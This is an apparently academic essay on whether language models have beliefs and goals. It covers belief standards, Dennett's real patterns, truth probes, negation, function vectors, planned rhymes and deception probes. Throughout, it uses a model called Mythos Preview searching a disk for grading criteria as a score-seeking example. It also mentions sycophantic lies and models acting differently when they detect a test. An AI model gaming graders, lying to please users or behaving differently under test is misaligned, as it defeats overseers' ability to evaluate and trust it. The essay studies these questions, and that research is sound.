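*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief. Such a representation would mark sentences as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and the model would use it when deciding what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers must look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work. For example, economists can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a model has no way to collect winnings. The conditions are matters of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

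Researchers might find a feature that is active on "Paris is the capital of France" and inactive on "Penguins can fly". They might label it "true" and hope to use it to learn whether Mythos Preview believed the grading criteria were on the disk.

**Accuracy** requires the feature to be right most of the time about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where many other properties correlate with truth. For example, a feature that tracks whether a sentence is easy to verify online would score well on capitals and penguins but be useless for a question about a private disk.

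**Coherence** requires the feature's readings to fit together. If it is active on "the criteria are on the disk", it should be inactive on "the criteria are not on the disk" and about equally active on "the disk contains the criteria". Its readings on combined sentences, such as "the criteria are on the disk and the user is in France", should also fit its readings on the parts. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the feature should not be active on both "the number is even" and "the number is odd". Some early truth probes failed when Herrmann and Levinstein added "not" to the test sentences. Coherence alone is not enough, because sentences that are true in a novel can be just as coherent as those that are true in the world.

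**Uniformity** requires that researchers can read the feature the same way on every subject. If a high value meant "true" for cities and "false" for arithmetic, they would need to know which meaning applied to read it. Uniformity matters because they want to calibrate the feature on facts they can check and then use it on questions they can't, such as whether the model thinks anyone will review its work.

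**Use** requires the feature to guide what the model does. If researchers suppress the feature while the model is processing "the criteria are on the disk", the model should stop searching or look somewhere else. If the search continues as before, the feature may carry information about what is true, but the model isn't acting on that information.

The last condition is substantial, because models do not always use what they represent. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that probes on six models from four families could detect what a user was trying to achieve with a message, even when the user never stated it. The models varied in whether they acted on this information. Someone with only the probe readings would have overestimated how well some of the models responded to their users.

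Even a feature that met all four conditions might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that it could be an acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent for the duration of a trial. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and have to be fairly consistent with one another. But acceptances vary with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see which affected the feature. This is especially relevant to chat models, since users often ask them to assume things for a task.

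### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts. They find strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world, but consider it an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act.

Their main example of a representation is in Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. That accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because the moves determine the position, and a probe that recovered the moves and had learned the rules could compute the position from them. The researchers therefore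 edited the activations to change what was on a square, and the model's predictions changed to match the edited board.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider theories that require more than information and causal influence. Some require representations to support sensible reasoning. There is evidence of this in Othello-GPT, which could predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game can reach. Others require representations to have the same structure as what they represent. When researchers gave GPT-3 examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, it could work out the codes for blues, which suggests that it had learned how the colours are related. A third group requires a history of selection, which training provides.

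None of this shows that a model wants anything. Othello-GPT represents the board, but it learned to predict legal moves, and there is no reason to think it tries to win. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

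They also think that questions about representation apply first to the language model, and questions about action to the chatbot built from it. So the network behind Mythos Preview could contain a detailed representation of how graders score work, while any disposition to seek a high score would belong to the Assistant character.

The filesystem search is a richer example of action than a move in a game, but one search is weak evidence of a stable disposition. The evidence would be stronger if the model still found the grading criteria after someone moved or renamed them, and didn't look for them when nobody was going to grade the work.

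### Function vectors and planned rhymes

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions need changes before they can apply to goals, because goals do not have to be accurate. The philosopher Iwan Williams, who co-wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, gives the example of a fridge with no beer in it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief, while someone who intends to put beer there should go and get some.

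In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams examines whether anything inside a model plays this second role. He takes five marks of intention from the philosophical literature, especially Michael Bratman's work, and compares them with two kinds of internal state that researchers have found. He explains the argument in *Iwan Williams*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

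The first kind is the function vector. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Todd and colleagues wanted to know how models pick up the task from the examples. They identified the attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that contributed most to success. They then averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and added up the averages:

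v(opposites) = sum over the chosen heads of mean(output of the head on opposites prompts)

When the researchers added this vector while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model produced "rare". They found different vectors for other tasks, such as translating English to Spanish or naming a country's capital.

The second kind comes from Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, in which researchers replace parts of a model with a simplified version made of sparse features and trace how the features affect one another. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature that promotes the word "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. This feature influenced the words in between as well as the last word, and suppressing it made "rabbit"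 an unlikely ending.

Williams's assessment of the two kinds of state comes out roughly as follows:

| Mark of intention | Function vectors | Planned rhyme words |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: it brings about what it represents | Partly met | Partly met |
| Distality: it can concern something well in the future | Met over short distances | Met over short distances |
| Abstraction: it can leave details open | Met: "give the opposite" applies to any suitable word | Met: some features specify only a rhyme |
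| Planning: it shapes other intentions and the steps towards the goal | Little evidence either way | Largely met |
| Commitment: it settles on one option and sticks to it | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |

These states only partly meet the requirement of directive function, for two reasons. First, on some theories, a state has the function of causing something only if it exists because it caused that thing in the past, as hearts exist because they pump blood. A model trained only to predict other people's text never had to produce any, so the power of these states to direct its writing may be a side effect. Second, a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and during this stage a feature that would later promote "rabbit" might only describe the text so far. The same feature could therefore act like a belief when the model is reading and like an intention when it is writing,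 and we could not tell which from its label.

Both kinds of state are distal in that they can concern output at least ten tokens later, according to Friedman and Duede's summary of the paper. Ten tokens is enough for a line of verse, but people also form intentions about much more distant events, such as their retirement.

The evidence of planning is better than one might expect. A feature for words that rhyme with "it" seems to activate features for particular words, including "rabbit", much as intending to take a holiday leads people to consider particular destinations. The chosen word then limits which words can come before it.

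The comparison is weakest on commitment. People can want to visit Denmark and Thailand in the same week, but rational people will not intend to do both. In the model, features for "habit" and other candidate endings were active at the same time as "rabbit", and they all seemed to affect the line. The model's final output is a set of probabilities from which the software picks a word, so the same prompt might lead to "rabbit" in only seven runs out of ten. Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that researchers might yet find a state that settles the choice, but he suspects that the problem is more fundamental, because models always have many features active at once and can perform well by making an outcome more likely without committing to it. Friedman and Duede reply that people keep back-up plans too.

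The abstract on the academic website PhilPeople describes the result as "mixed" and says that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. This result is useful for goal attribution because it suggests that ascribing a plan to the model will work well for predicting the middle of a line, but less well for predicting that the model will keep to the plan if something nudges it towards another word.

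Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, later tested whether the rhyme result holds beyond Claude, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions on 23 models with public weights. By adding a vector at the end of the first line, they could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They found similar planning in question answering, where a model that will answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. The effect appeared in models with as few as a billion parameters.

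In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui report less uniform results. They could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families of models they studied, and more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs to test whether the models depended on this information, only Gemma-3-27B did. The two studies may be compatible, because adding a vector can push a model towards a rhyme even if the model doesn't normally rely on information at that point. If so, successful steering shows that a state can direct behaviour, but researchers need a separate test to show that it usually does.

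Some apparent plans may also have a simpler explanation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers strengthened features that promote a particular word while models continued fragments of simple stories. Strengthening the feature for "dream" often led to phrases such as "American dream". Larger models were better at reaching the word and more likely to adapt the text before it. The models might be planning, or the feature might only promote familiar phrases that end in "dream". The researchers describe their uncertainty as "rather high".

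### What the view predicts

In 2026 Anthropic described its emotion research in terms a representationalist would recognize, stating that to call a model "desperate" is to point to a measurable pattern of activity inside it. On this reading, the word describes more than how the model's replies sound, and researchers can check for the pattern and may find that it is absent.

The view therefore predicts that a correctly labelled feature will have the causal role its label implies. Steering with a "desperate" feature should make a model more likely to do what desperate people do, such as cut corners, and not only to use the word "desperate". For goals, that role includes combining with beliefs to produce actions. A feature for wanting a high score should make the model search the disk when it represents the scoring criteria as being there, and ask the user when it represents the user as having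 them. A feature that triggers a search in both situations is more like a reflex than a goal, even if it is labelled as a goal.

The view also implies that internal evidence should sometimes overrule behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses a language model to interview job applicants and explain its recommendations. The explanations might be sensible and consistent even though the model was relying on the applicants' race. If researchers found that the model represented race and that its recommendations changed when they altered this representation, they should believe the internal evidence over the explanations.

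Internal evidence could also clear a model of lying. Suppose a model tells a user that a file does not exist, although it opened the file an hour earlier. This looks like a lie, but if a feature that meets the four conditions marks "the file exists" as false, the model has probably made a mistake. Researchers would be justified in trusting the feature over the transcript only if the feature had already predicted what models do in many other cases, so even here their trust in the internal evidence would depend partly on behaviour.

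## The view that beliefs and goals are patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that behaviour determines what a model believes and wants, and is not only evidence for whether to trust a feature. On this view, if ascribing a desire for a high score predicts a model's behaviour better than any other interpretation does, then the model wants a high score, whatever is going on inside it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's blunt statement that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

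The designer of a chess program once complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, points out that this was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit might have come from a scoring rule that rewards each piece for the number of squares it attacks, since a queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece.

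To prove the designer wrong, an engineer would need to show that the program usually kept its queen at home, or that some other description predicted its play better. Searching the code for this belief and finding nothing would not be enough. On this view, a goal attribution competes with other attributions, and with the claim that no attribution predicts well, but can't compete with an account of the code.

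Facts about mechanism can still count against an attribution indirectly, by showing that it predicts behaviour badly. Suppose again that Mythos Preview listed every directory at the start of every task. An interpretationist would agree that a desire for a higher score was not why it searched, because such a model also searches when nobody will grade its work.

### Why a useful pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers the worry that this view treats beliefs as fictions by explaining what makes any pattern real. He printed six images of 900 dots each. Every row originally alternated between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, which produced five black bars. He then added varying amounts of random noise to the images. Someone sending one of these images can list all the dots, which takes 900 bits, or state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions.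 For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

How much the rule saves depends on the noise. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong, at random, then by a standard result in information theory the shortest list of errors takes on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

and stating the rule adds a few more. With 1% of the dots wrong, the errors take about 73 bits. With 25% wrong they take about 730, which is still a saving. With half of them wrong they take the full 900, so the rule is useless. One of the six images was in this position. The same program had produced it, but Dennett was reluctant to say that the bars were still there, because he thought there was something contradictory about a pattern that nobody could detect even in principle.

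Belief and goal attributions are also short descriptions that are sometimes wrong. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, but you could not realistically predict it by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles. People accept some errors because these attributions make prediction so much easier.

Two descriptions of the same data can both be real patterns. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both get rich from their bets. Similarly, one engineer might predict Mythos Preview from its apparent desire for a high score while another predicts it from hundreds of features. Even if the second engineer is right more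 often, the desire could still be a real pattern.

Another of his examples, the Game of Life, is especially hard for the replacement view to accommodate. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell comes on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are, and is otherwise off. This rule is enough to predict everything that happens on the grid, and nothing is hidden. But a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. Someone who recognized the arrangement could predict its future by working out White's best move, instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The chess-level predictions are riskier, since stray cells might drift in and break the machine. They are still about the same grid, though, and a complete and perfectly accurate account of the mechanism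 does not discredit them.

Fodor held that the pattern in behaviour is real only if there is a matching pattern of structures in the brain, which noise partly hides from observers. Dennett thought the pattern in behaviour could be the combined effect of many small details, none of which resembles it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, because natural selection favoured wings that did. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett distinguishing the claim that belief ascriptions pick out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain produces it. He thought the evidence had put the first claim beyond doubt, and that people could accept it while doubting the second.

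### Reading beliefs off the brain

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, imagines Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are bad and want to help his son, or he may love his son too much to see their faults. If he knows, he will never admit it, so both hypotheses fit everything he ever does. Dennett asks whether a brain scientist could settle the question by working out how Sam's brain stores beliefs and then reading the hidden one. He suspects that this idea makes no sense, though he admits that it is tempting.

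One of Dennett's reasons is that a scientist who could read beliefs in the brain should also be able to write them. Suppose the scientist wires "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into Tom, who is an only child. When a friend asks whether he has siblings, Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may be baffled and take back what he said, or he may insist that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, he has not acquired a belief. To give him one, the scientist would have to add many others that fit with it. In the interview *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett compares a state like Tom's to a brain growth that makes someone parrot a sentence. The edited GPT-J was in a somewhat similar condition, since its new belief about the Eiffel Tower was patchy at best.

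A stored sentence may not be a belief even if nobody has tampered with it. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads aloud that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the line and would have given it as his answer to win a thousand dollars, but he did not count it among his beliefs. Language models can reproduce many such lines.

A brain also could not store everything it knows as sentences. People know that salt is not green, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and countless similar things, so they must work most of them out when they need them. This requires knowing which stored sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If the brain stored that knowledge as more sentences, it would need further knowledge to use those, and so on without end. Some knowledge therefore has to lie in how the system operates.

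Dennett was more hopeful about reading judgements, the thoughts that people have one at a time and could put into words. But people's judgements can misrepresent their beliefs. Even if the scientist showed that Sam's last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, Sam might have been deceiving himself. Both hypotheses explain Sam's behaviour equally well, so Dennett doubted that Sam definitely had one belief or the other. If he is right, Chalmers's thought log could correctly record every judgement a model makes and still leave open what the model believes.

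This is hard to accept about Sam, but real cases are seldom so evenly balanced. Someone could show Sam similar paintings without naming the artist and ask what he thought of them. His answers would be evidence about how he saw his son's work, and nobody would need to look inside his head to get it.

Dennett did allow internal structure to decide some things. He remarked that we could not think if our brains were as homogeneous as jelly, and he accepted that internal representations might turn out to be necessary for cognition. However, he thought that what an internal state represents depends on what it does in the whole system. He cited research on locusts that found neural signals accurately encoding the position of the wings. When the scientists blocked these signals and substituted random ones, the locusts flew just as well, so they apparently made no use of the signals. Similarly, a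 probe can decode information from a language model that the model does not use.

Internal structure also determines how a system produces its behaviour. In Dennett's example, engineers build a robot called Ruth, whose internal processes copy those of a woman called Mary, and another called Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes its results differently. Dennett held that if Mary believes something, both robots believe it too. Sally may take longer to respond or make different mistakes. Explaining why would require studying her internal processes, but Dennett did not think belief ascriptions were meant to explain such differences.

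### Four ways a goal could relate to an algorithm

Even if some structure inside a model produces the pattern in its behaviour, that structure need not closely match the pattern. The two could be related in at least four ways, and which one holds matters to anyone who hopes to detect deception by looking inside a model.

The simplest way to replace a description of a model's mental states is to measure one internal variable for each state. For example, some chat models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so a researcher can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading of that direction. A deception detector would be just as simple if deception had its own direction, though researchers would still need confirmed cases of deception to test it.

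A complex state might instead be composed of simpler ones. To deceive a user strategically, a model needs to represent what the user believes, predict how the user will react to a false statement, and have some aim that the reaction would serve. Each of these could have its own feature even if deception has none. A detector would then have to recognize the combination and ignore falsehoods that do not depend on it. For example, a model trained to tell everyone that the sky is green, regardless of what they believe or how they react, is not deceiving anyone strategically.

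Networks may also contain redundant copies of a state. A model might store the same fact in three different ways and use one or another depending on how the user words the question. If researchers found one copy and suppressed it, the model might behave as before, and they might wrongly conclude that it had never relied on the fact. Separate copies could also help explain why the edit to GPT-J worked for some prompts and not others.

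Finally, a state may be tacit, meaning that no part of the system corresponds to it. For example, a chess machine that uses tree search explores possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and works backwards to the best move. It makes sense to say that this machine knows a knight move is better than a pawn move in a certain position, because it will reliably play the knight move. But it has no stored entry for this fact. Its knowledge consists in being able to carry out the search. The other program's belief about its queen was tacit too.

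The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these things are organized. If a model's goal is tacit, a researcher who examines every feature and then asks which one is the goal is making the same mistake.

Interpretationists can accept all four possibilities. Representationalists can accept three of them, since a state with several parts or copies can still have the right content and causal role. They would have to deny that a system with only a tacit goal really has that goal. Different states in one model may fall under different possibilities. The refusal direction shows that simple correspondences do occur, so deception is not necessarily tacit. But failing to find a deception feature would not show that a model was honest.

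### Studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to identify beliefs even when there is a single variable to find. A typical probe learns from one set of labelled sentences, so its output of "true" does not show whether the model believes a claim or has only accepted it for the current task. The choice of concept also matters. Probes on Othello-playing models gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the board in terms of black and white or whose turn it was.

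A single reading would be even less informative if models have fragmented beliefs, as some philosophers think people do. Someone may know that a friend has moved house and still drive to the old address. Asking what this person "really" believes may be less useful than finding out which belief guides them in which situations.

These are good reasons not to rely on one probe and one dataset, but they don't show that probes are useless for distinguishing attitudes. Researchers could use a dataset that varies the stakes and the evidence, which affect acceptances and beliefs differently. Friedman and Duede are probably right that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself, but researchers who can read activations at every step are well placed to attempt it.

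Friedman and Duede make a similar point about context when they discuss planning. Williams doubted that a model commits to a rhyme, because features for "habit" stay active and influence the line while the model is heading for "rabbit". They reply that sensible planners often carry out their plan in a way that keeps a second option open. For example, someone planning a picnic might pick a park with a café in case it rains. The possibility of rain affects the plan, but the person still intends to have a picnic. The second rhyme could therefore be a sign of planning much like our own. The activations Williams discusses fit both readings. It would help to know whether the model turns to "habit" mainly when something blocks "rabbit", as one would expect of a back-up plan, or whether the two compete until the end.

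Friedman and Duede take their general lesson from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that studies of neural circuits need to start from behaviour. Weakly electric fish produce an electric field and locate objects by the distortions in it. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catching prey, they realized that signals reaching the whole body mostly came from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produced signals that reached only a small part of it. They then tried these narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Researchers who study deception with short stories about con artists could similarly miss a mechanism that operates only when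 a model misleads a user during a long coding task.

They therefore propose treating conversation as a language model's natural environment and varying it systematically. Researchers can change the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. They should also look for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A staged conflict between the grading criteria and the user's instructions would be such a test of the claim that Mythos Preview wanted a high score, because a model that cared only about the user's wishes would be very unlikely to follow the criteria.

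One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede note that this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs. For Dennett, a sufficiently predictive pattern would settle that a model has beliefs, whereas Friedman and Duede think researchers can often leave the question open.

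According to Friedman and Duede, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the stronger position that findings from mechanistic interpretability are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its circuitry. Scientists who recorded only the firing of neurons would never discover the module, yet could not explain how the brain works without it.

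The chess program supports the claim that internal findings are not necessary, since its designer's rival identified the belief from how it played. The locusts' unused signals suggest that such findings are not sufficient. The imagined module is less convincing when applied to language models, because researchers can record every computation that affects the output. They could still miss a tacit goal, since they could examine all the relevant computations without finding one that stands for it. Friedman and Duede themselves expect interpretability to produce important results, provided that researchers learn from behaviour what to look for.

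### Differences that no test has revealed

Suppose two models behave identically in a thousand tests, in which the grading criteria always reward exactly what the user asked for. One model has learned to satisfy graders and the other to satisfy users. They then behave differently in a task where the criteria conflict with the user's instructions. It is natural to say that they had different goals all along, because of something inside them. But if goals were only patterns in observed behaviour, the models' goals would not have differed until that last task.

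An interpretationist should reply that the pattern includes what a system would do in situations it has not yet faced. Dennett described a computer program as a very complicated specification of a disposition, and he thought Sally shared Ruth's beliefs because their programs specified the same disposition. By this standard, the two models had different goals from the start. Jones and Brown could both get rich because both of their patterns were in the series. Engineers who disagree about what one of these models wants are in a different position, because one of them will lose money betting on its behaviour as soon as the criteria and the instructions conflict.

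Internal evidence has an important role in this reply, because researchers cannot stage every situation and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. Friedman and Duede accept that findings about behaviour in one context may not hold in another, and regard the resulting caution as a virtue of their approach. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of what it will do in untested contexts. If researchers find that one model's choices depend on a feature that tracks what graders reward, they have a reason to expect that model to side with the grader, and an idea of which conflict to stage next.

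A representationalist might say that if an internal state explains why the model would side with the grader, the interpretationist has conceded that this state is the goal. The interpretationist can agree that the goal depends on that state in this particular model, but maintain that the state counts as a goal only because of what it would lead the model to do. Suppose researchers staged the conflict in many different ways and the model always sided with the user. They might suspect that it wanted a high score but that something else outweighed this desire. The desire should then affect what the model does once they remove the other consideration. If it never did, they would have good reason to change the feature's label.

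The two views still disagree about systems that differ inside but would behave alike in every possible situation. An interpretationist has to say that such systems have all the same beliefs and goals, which some people will find unacceptable. No behavioural test could settle this disagreement, but researchers do not need to settle it to predict what a partly tested model will do. Both views give them reason to use the feature as evidence of what the model would do, as long as it tracks what graders reward and is not simply active whenever a text mentions grades.

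## Does a feature represent what its label says?

A feature that tracks what graders reward and a feature that is active whenever a text mentions grades could be most active on many of the same passages. Researchers who saw only those passages might label both "grading". On the replacement view, the reader supplies the word, and a different word would do just as well. Representationalists think each feature represents one or the other, so a label can be wrong even if nobody has noticed. An interpretationist would ask which label better predicts when the feature is active and what the model does as a result. If two labels could never lead to different predictions, an interpretationist would see no disagreement between them.

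In practice, rival labels nearly always lead to different predictions somewhere, and researchers can look for the cases where they do.

### Two labels for one detector

Friedman and Duede worry that a probe trained to detect truth might detect something that usually accompanies it, such as being widely believed by experts. Suppose researchers train a probe on 100 statements, and the labels "true" and "widely believed" agree on 95 of them. The other five are popular errors, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", and truths that few people accept. A probe that perfectly detected whether a statement is widely believed would classify 95% of the statements correctly as true or false.

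Real truth detectors also make mistakes. One that is wrong about 5% of statements at random would get the same overall score, and only the five unusual statements would tell the two detectors apart:

| Detector | All 100 statements | The 95 where the labels agree | The five where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is widely believed, without errors | 95 right | 95 right | 0 right |
| What is true, with 5% random errors | about 95 right | about 90 right | nearly 5 right |

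To tell the two detectors apart, the researchers need statements on which the labels disagree. On 100 of those, the first detector would get none right and the second about 95. Collecting more statements on which the labels agree would not help, because both detectors would still score 95% on 10,000 of them.

The model may also share the popular error. A feature that tracks what the model takes to be true would then fail on the same statement as a feature that tracks popular belief. To rule this out, researchers need other evidence that the model doesn't share the error, such as its correcting the error when asked. They also have to identify the right alternative explanations for the feature, since statements that separate "true" from "widely believed" may not separate "true" from "easy to verify".

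### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes are the best-studied example of this problem. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review their history in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, which raised hopes of a lie detector. These probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements. A probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" may only be detecting that Paris and France are associated.

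In 2024, Marks and Tegmark presented evidence for a general truth direction, which they could find using statements with one topic or structure and then apply to others. Bürger and colleagues explained the earlier failures by proposing that models have two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and the other gives reversed readings on negated statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Bürger and colleagues' detector as combining a reading for truth with one for whether the sentence is negated.

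*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to compute the two truth directions. Researchers write each fact in four forms, average the activations for each form, and subtract:

affirmative direction = mean(true, without "not") − mean(false, without "not")

negated direction = mean(true, with "not") − mean(false, with "not")

The sum of these gives the general direction, and the difference gives the one that is sensitive to negation.

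Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the sentence pairs a city with its own country and −2 if it doesn't, regardless of "not". The affirmative direction is then (1, 2) − (−1, −2), or (2, 4). Projecting each activation onto this direction, without dividing by its length, gives these readings:

| Sentence | Activation | Reading on (2, 4) |
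|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 |

A researcher who tested only the first two sentences would think the probe was perfect, but it gets the other two backwards. For the negated sentences, the direction is (1, −2) − (−1, 2), or (2, −4). Adding the two directions gives (4, 0), which measures only truth, and subtracting them gives (0, 8), which measures only whether the city and country match.

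Poulis and colleagues found much the same thing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

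At layer 7, the direction sensitive to negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing. The model seems to first compute whether the city and country match and only later take account of "not". The label "truth" would therefore be wrong for a probe at layer 7 and much better for one a few layers later, although both would do equally well on their training sentences.

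### How general is a truth direction?

Even the later probes have limits. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts. Probes also did worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as when judging the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions the probes found.

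In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. The team then tested the probes on two kinds of lie that separate truth from things that usually go with it.

In the first, the model answered a science question and then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. Probes trained on the ordinary types of truth scored only about 0.55 on both.

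The second result, a score near 0.55, fits neither of the two obvious labels. A probe that tracked only whether a statement was true should have scored close to 0, since the true statements were the lies, and one that tracked only what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The probes may have been tracking a mixture of the two or something else that usually goes with both.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them, so a more general direction exists. But after they removed the most general directions from the activations, they still found others that worked for one type of truth and performed close to chance on the rest. They conclude that models contain truth directions with many degrees of generality. "The truth feature" could refer to any of these. The evidence that the model uses a direction is weakest for the most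 general one, since steering with it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering with the narrower ones increased it.

Further training can also make a label less accurate. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter model without chat training, but 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who validated a probe before chat training would have to validate it again afterwards.

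High scores can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a deception probe for a small open model on lies about one subject, such as history, and tested it on lies about two others. The probe scored a perfect 1.000 in all six combinations. This doesn't establish that it found a general deception feature, because all the lies used the same template and, as the researchers acknowledge, the probe may have learned to recognize that template. Changing the subject couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so they suggest training on one format of deception and testing on another.

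### Mine or yours

So far, the labels that failed were too ambitious. For Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves, researchers had a reasonable label that was slightly wrong, and correcting it made the model's activations much easier to read.

The first researchers to study the model labelled each disc "black" or "white". They needed non-linear probes to read the board, because linear probes, which use a single direction for each property, did badly. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, and linear probes worked well.

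Suppose a direction has the value +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc's value is then +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, which averages to zero over a game, and the same is true of white discs. A researcher who subtracts the white average from the black average gets zero, and might conclude that the model has no simple representation of the board. The "mine or yours" code also suits the task, because in these terms the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

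Friedman and Duede cite the case as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. It is also evidence that labels don't come entirely from the reader, because researchers brought "black" and "white" to the model and a different pair of labels fitted the activations better. However, the measurements don't support "mine" over "belonging to whoever moves next", because both labels pick out the same discs in every position, though only "mine" suggests that the model thinks of itself as a player.

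### Are single neurons easier to label?

Some labels might fit loosely because the feature itself mixes several unrelated concepts, which no short label could describe. Research from late 2026 suggests that this kind of mixing is less common among neurons than people had thought. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, and about 7% have two related functions.

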